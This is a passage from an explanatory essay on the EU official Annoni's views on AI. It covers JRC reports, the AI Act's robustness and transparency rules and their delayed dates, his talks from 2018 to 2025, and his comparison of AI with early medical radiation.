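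The EU later adopted rules on most of these subjects. The main rules are in Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

| Subject | Hamon and colleagues, 2020 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Explainability by design where a system may harm fundamental rights | Article 13: the organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output, and receives instructions on its accuracy and limits |
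| Errors | Standard tests of robustness | Article 15: suitable levels of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life |
| Attacks | A public catalogue of known weaknesses and remedies | Article 15: measures against attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples |
| Certificates | A possible expiry date | Article 44: certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the system |

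Article 13 serves the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, so it is narrower than the word "explainability" suggests. A rejected job applicant has to rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, Articles 13 and 15 apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote its guide to the robustness rules while the amendment was pending. In late 2026 a company therefore needs to check the original dates against the amendment.

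AESIA was also still waiting for the European standard on accuracy and robustness. The standard tests that Hamon and colleagues had called for in 2020 were among the slowest parts of the system to arrive.

### The COVID-19 report

The JRC also published *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation* (2020), on early lessons from the COVID-19 crisis. Craglia, who had edited the 2018 report, edited this one too, and his co-authors included Nativi, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez. They argued that the pandemic had sped up the adoption of AI and the sharing of data, but had also increased concerns about democracy and inequality. Annoni is not listed as an author. He retired in April 2020, weeks after the pandemic reached Europe, so he would have had little time to contribute.

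### Did the JRC help to make the AI Act?

AI Watch introduced the AI Act on its home page with the line "Our scientific input helped to make it possible", but did not say there which research it meant. The best evidence for this claim would be citations in the documents where the Commission argued for the law, chiefly the 2020 White Paper and the impact assessment that accompanied the 2021 proposal.

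The Commission cites a 2019 study of juvenile justice in Catalonia by Songül Tolan, Marius Miron, Emilia Gómez and Carlos Castillo in a footnote to the White Paper. It uses the study to show that software for predicting reoffending can treat men and women, or nationals and foreigners, differently. Tolan and Gómez worked at the JRC and had co-written the 2018 report. The citation shows that JRC research helped the Commission describe a danger, but not that the researchers shaped the legal remedy.

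There is also evidence that DG CONNECT and the JRC cooperated directly. Two DG CONNECT officials commented on the 2020 definition before it came out. In his slides, Nativi described a joint working group of DG CONNECT and the JRC that was matching international AI standards to the requirements of the coming regulation. This was before the Commission published its proposal, so JRC staff were involved in the preparations. However, their task was to find standards that could support the requirements, not to choose them.

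The closest link between a publication with Annoni's name on it and a specific provision of the Act is in Article 15. In the 2021 proposal, the Commission named three weaknesses specific to AI: data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". Hamon and colleagues had used the same three categories in the same order, and all three go back to the cybersecurity chapter of the 2018 report. The first two terms are common in computer security, but "model flaws" is less common, which makes borrowing plausible. However, the article has no footnotes, and its drafters could have taken the categories from elsewhere.

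The broader similarities are weaker evidence because both texts drew on the High-Level Expert Group. Hamon and colleagues built on the group's seven requirements, and AI Watch describes the Act's approach as based on "a subset of these seven requirements". The law would probably have included robustness and transparency even without the JRC's report.

Some readers saw the report as a sign of future regulation. CECE, which represents makers of construction equipment, titled its article about the report *European Commission’s technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*. The article shows what industry expected, but it does not show whether the Commission's drafters used the report.

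The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's impact assessment had not shown how the proposed rules would affect the EU's appeal to investors in AI. The JRC's measurements did not fill this important gap. AI Watch had been estimating AI investment since its early days, but the Commission could not predict from estimates of past spending alone how investors would respond to the proposed law.

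## What Annoni has said about AI in his own talks

Teams wrote the JRC's reports, so it is hard to tell from them what Annoni himself thought about AI. His talks are better evidence, though the record is patchy. Some are documented by his own slides, which are mostly headings and short phrases, and others only by a brief summary from the society he led or a newspaper. Until April 2020 he spoke as a Commission official, with the JRC's name on his slides, and officials seldom contradict their employer's policy in public.

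### Talks as an official

On 13 November 2018, three weeks before the JRC published its report on AI, Annoni spoke at ITAPA, a Slovak congress on digital technology and government. He had a ten-minute slot, according to ITAPA's *Program* (2018). His slides, *Digital transformation and Artificial Intelligence*, included a page headed "Artificial Intelligence Is Not Bias-Free". On another, headed "Rise of the machines", he made only the point that nobody knew how personal assistants shape human behaviour. He expected both good and bad effects on jobs and the economy, unevenly spread, with polarisation within countries.

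He concluded that Europeans should embrace AI's opportunities "but not uncritically". He said no member state could succeed alone, so the EU needed a common approach that was "ethical & inclusive by design" and built on industries where Europe was already strong, such as robotics and automated vehicles. His last conclusion was that the future "is not written yet", and the abstract of the Joint Research Centre's 2018 report uses almost the same words. The talk was largely a preview of that report, so it is weak evidence of any separate opinion he held.

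Annoni made a fuller argument about jobs in the abstract of the talk, *Digital transformation and AI*. He wrote that earlier waves of technology tended to affect one sector and one part of the world at a time, so displaced workers could find jobs elsewhere. Digital technology was affecting every sector across the world at once, so its effects were likely to be deeper. This is a reasonable worry, but it depends on jobs disappearing faster than new ones arise, and he gave no figures for either.

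Annoni spoke to a different audience at a Digital Earth symposium held in Florence on 24–27 September 2019. His slides again carried the JRC's name. In *Digital Earth*, Annoni (2019) was more optimistic about work than before, listing better jobs and better decisions among AI's opportunities. He then turned to facial recognition. San Francisco had just become the first US city to ban its agencies, including the police, from using it. Annoni's slide included the statement that face surveillance is "incompatible with a healthy democracy", but a stray quotation mark at the end suggests that he was quoting somebody else. The slide does not show whether he would have supported such a ban in Europe.

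A slide on trust in one of Annoni's talks had only three phrases: "algorithmic authority" (people's readiness to accept what software tells them), "algorithm bias" and "Regulation vs Innovation". He did not write down how he would resolve the conflict between regulation and innovation.

His closing advice to scientists was to address ethical and security problems "when they emerge", for example by being ethical and secure by design. These are different strategies, because designers have to anticipate problems and many emerge only once people are using the product. He also thought that bad examples could inspire good ones, and suggested using personal profiles to serve people's needs better. The 2018 report had proposed a right to refuse profiling. The two positions are compatible if people can opt out, but Annoni evidently saw profiling as useful as well as dangerous.

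Annoni's undated *Message from the President* of the International Society for Digital Earth seems to come from the same period, because he mentions work with "my team" on AI and other new technologies. He lists further challenges, including the privacy of personal data, the "dual use" of infrastructure and the energy use of intensive computing. He does not explain "dual use", but a 2023 paper he co-wrote uses the term for a platform that serves both the public good and business.

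### The comparison with nuclear technology

Annoni had been retired for two and a half years when he joined a panel on AI ethics in Madrid on 21 October 2022. The host was AI4Gov, a university programme on AI in public services. The account of his speech is a short summary on his own society's website, the International Society for Digital Earth's *ISDE President was invited to the AI4Gov Open Event in Madrid Spain* (2022). He compared AI with nuclear technology, and the argument seems to run as follows:

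1. Doctors began to use nuclear technology before they knew its effects.
2. People likewise know too little about the effects of AI.
3. Governments should therefore study the effects and assess the risks before they make rules.
4. They should then regulate sector by sector, where appropriate.

The summary does not include the claim about ignorance of AI's effects, but the comparison depends on it. Annoni had told the ITAPA congress something similar about personal assistants.

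The history is accurate. Doctors took up X-rays and radium within a few years of their discovery in the 1890s, many early radiologists suffered burns and cancers, and the first international recommendations on protection came only in 1928. But those injuries happened because doctors used radiation before anyone understood it, not because it was regulated too early. The obvious lesson is to limit use until the effects are clearer, which is different from delaying the rules. If governments wait for evidence while companies go on selling AI, the public is in much the same position as the early patients. Nothing in the summary indicates whether Annoni wanted to restrict the use of AI in the meantime.

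Some effects of AI are also better understood than others. In 2022 nobody could say how years of talking to a personal assistant affect a person. But Annoni had already listed bias as a fact in 2018, and JRC researchers had documented it in software that predicts reoffending, so governments did not need to wait for more basic research before acting on it.

Radiation is also easier to study than AI. A given dose of X-rays affects the body the same way now as it did in 1900, so a good measurement remains valid. AI systems change from year to year, and their effects depend on how people use them. An assessment may be out of date by the time a parliament passes a law based on it.

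Studying AI before regulating it also presents a practical difficulty. The 2018 report identified lack of access to training data as the main obstacle to public audits, and Annoni complained at Ispra in 2019 that no official data on AI fitted his purpose. Companies rarely hand over such information unless the law requires it, so some regulation may have to come before the evidence.

The argument for sectoral rules is that the same error does more harm in some sectors than in others. A bad diagnosis can kill, while a bad film recommendation does little harm, and medical regulators know most about diagnosis. Nuclear technology, however, is a poor example of a purely sectoral approach. A single European directive, adopted in 2013, covers radiation protection for patients, workers and the general public, and more specific rules for hospitals and power stations add to it.

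General-purpose models make the sectoral approach harder still, because one language model can mark essays, summarise medical records and write software. A flaw in it may affect schools, hospitals and banks at once, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Annoni himself wrote in 2018 that digital technology affects all sectors together, which is the premise of this objection. However, such models were not yet at the centre of public debate at the time of the Madrid panel, less than six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

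Waiting for evidence can also mean acting too late. X-ray machines spread from clinic to clinic, but a software company can change a product for millions of users in a day. By the time researchers have measured the effects, people may depend on the product and other companies may have built businesses on it.

Annoni could reply that assessing risks first does not require waiting for people to get hurt. Developers or public bodies can test a model before its release, and regulators in every sector can use the results. His phrase "when appropriate" also allows for some rules that apply across sectors. According to the European Commission, the JRC has now collected outside scientific reports on how to assess the computing power, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, to help put the AI Act into practice. Also speaking in Madrid, Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitisation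 and AI, described plans for a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies could prepare for the AI Act.

This reply works for dangers that a test can detect, but less well for slow effects on jobs or behaviour, which appear only after many people have used a system for a long time. Annoni had been most uncertain about those slow effects.

### How far he differed from the AI Act

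The Commission had proposed the AI Act, which applies across all sectors, eighteen months before the Madrid panel. NKFIH, Hungary's research and innovation office, lists the Act's four risk levels (unacceptable, high, specific transparency and minimal) and notes that general-purpose models have separate rules.

Annoni's position was closer to the Act's approach than the word "sectoral" suggests. Many of the Act's high-risk duties depend on what people use a system for, and the EU presents the Act as intervening only where existing laws leave a gap. He differed mainly in wanting risk assessment to come before the rules, whereas the Act sets up a general framework and then requires developers to assess risks within it. The Act also bans some practices in every sector.

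One paragraph by somebody else is not enough evidence that he opposed the law. A few months later, he and ten co-authors described it, without criticism, as the world's first attempt to regulate AI "horizontally", meaning across sectors.

### Principles without instructions

On 18 November 2022, Annoni surveyed his field in the first of his society's international lectures, for which his slides exist. In *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Digital Earth*, Annoni (2022) observed that guidelines on AI ethics had multiplied and mostly promoted the same principles, such as transparency, justice, accountability and privacy, but that guidance on how to apply them was missing. He expected more regulations and standards to enforce the principles in the near future.

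His other difficulty was specific to Digital Earth. Its data cover the whole planet, but people in different places balance the same principles differently. If an aid agency uses AI to map every building in an informal settlement from satellite images, residents of one city may welcome the map because it helps them get water pipes, while residents of another may fear that the authorities will use it to evict them. Both groups may believe in privacy and fairness, but no single rule about publishing such maps will suit both.

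Annoni based the lecture on a draft of *Digital earth*, a paper he published with Nativi and other colleagues in March 2023. He was the first of its eleven authors and the corresponding author. The paper's passages on AI ethics cite several works by co-author Caroline Gevaert, so the ideas in them may be hers as much as his.

The authors also saw a practical conflict between efficiency and trust, because AI can be useful even when nobody can follow its reasoning. They found that methods for auditing AI against ethical guidelines were still scarce. Geographic data add two complications. Overlaying datasets can lead to uses their collectors never intended, and someone who studies people through a satellite image is far removed from them.

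Location is also unusually revealing, because anyone who follows a person's movements for long enough can infer where that person lives, works and shops. Annoni and colleagues gave Clearview as an example of facial data collection. The company had more than 10 billion facial images and was aiming for 100 billion, or about 14 for every person on Earth. The AI Act later banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build such databases.

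They also worried about fakes. In one series of Google Earth images, buildings visible in earlier and later years are missing from 2010. Militaries had retouched aerial photographs long before that, they noted, but AI was making it much easier. They proposed that providers of Digital Earth platforms set standards for themselves, a milder measure than a law. For drones, many of which use AI, they thought a ban unrealistic and preferred rules that kept safety requirements while allowing more uses. This is close to the Madrid panel's sectoral approach.

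### Talks in 2024 and 2025

AI featured less in Annoni's later talks, at least in other people's accounts. On 20 November 2024 he addressed a meeting of European aerial surveying companies. The International Society for Digital Earth's *ISDE President Invited to Give a Keynote at EAASI Summit 2024* (2024) presents his main theme as a future in which drones, satellites and aircraft together feed a live digital model of the planet, and does not mention AI.

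He was more direct in a webinar on the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, for the Polytechnic University of Milan on 26 March 2025. His society summarised the talk in *ISDE President Featured as Speaker at Polytechnic University of Milan Webinar*. He wanted the metaverse to have many competing platforms instead of one. On "AI winters", the periods when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, he said that AI would keep maturing whatever people called the 2020s. He and his co-authors had written in 2023 that AI's new "spring" might be here to stay.

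In April 2025 Annoni spoke at a Digital Earth symposium in Chongqing. Yan (2025) reports in *Digital Earth symposium opens in Chongqing with focus on SDGs*, for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, that he praised China's work on AI-powered satellites and digital twins, which are virtual copies of real things that update from live data. He also called for more open science. None of these three accounts mentions a danger from AI, but they are short summaries of talks on other subjects, so they are poor evidence that he had stopped worrying.

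### The risks he stressed

Annoni talked most often about the risks of AI for bias, privacy, security, jobs and unequal effects. He discussed jobs mainly while he was at the JRC, and fakes and location privacy mainly after he left, which fits his return to geographic data.

Annoni did not discuss loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, in his slides from ITAPA, Florence or the 2022 lecture. He and his co-authors did not discuss it in their treatment of AI ethics and governance either, where human oversight appears only in a list of UNESCO principles. This doesn't mean he had considered and dismissed the danger, since he was usually speaking to officials or geographers about systems already in use, and the 2018 report had put general AI many years away.

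Annoni took his comparison between AI and nuclear technology from medicine, where the harm came from doctors who meant well but did not know enough. People who fear losing control of AI often compare it with nuclear technology too, but they usually have weapons and international treaties in mind.
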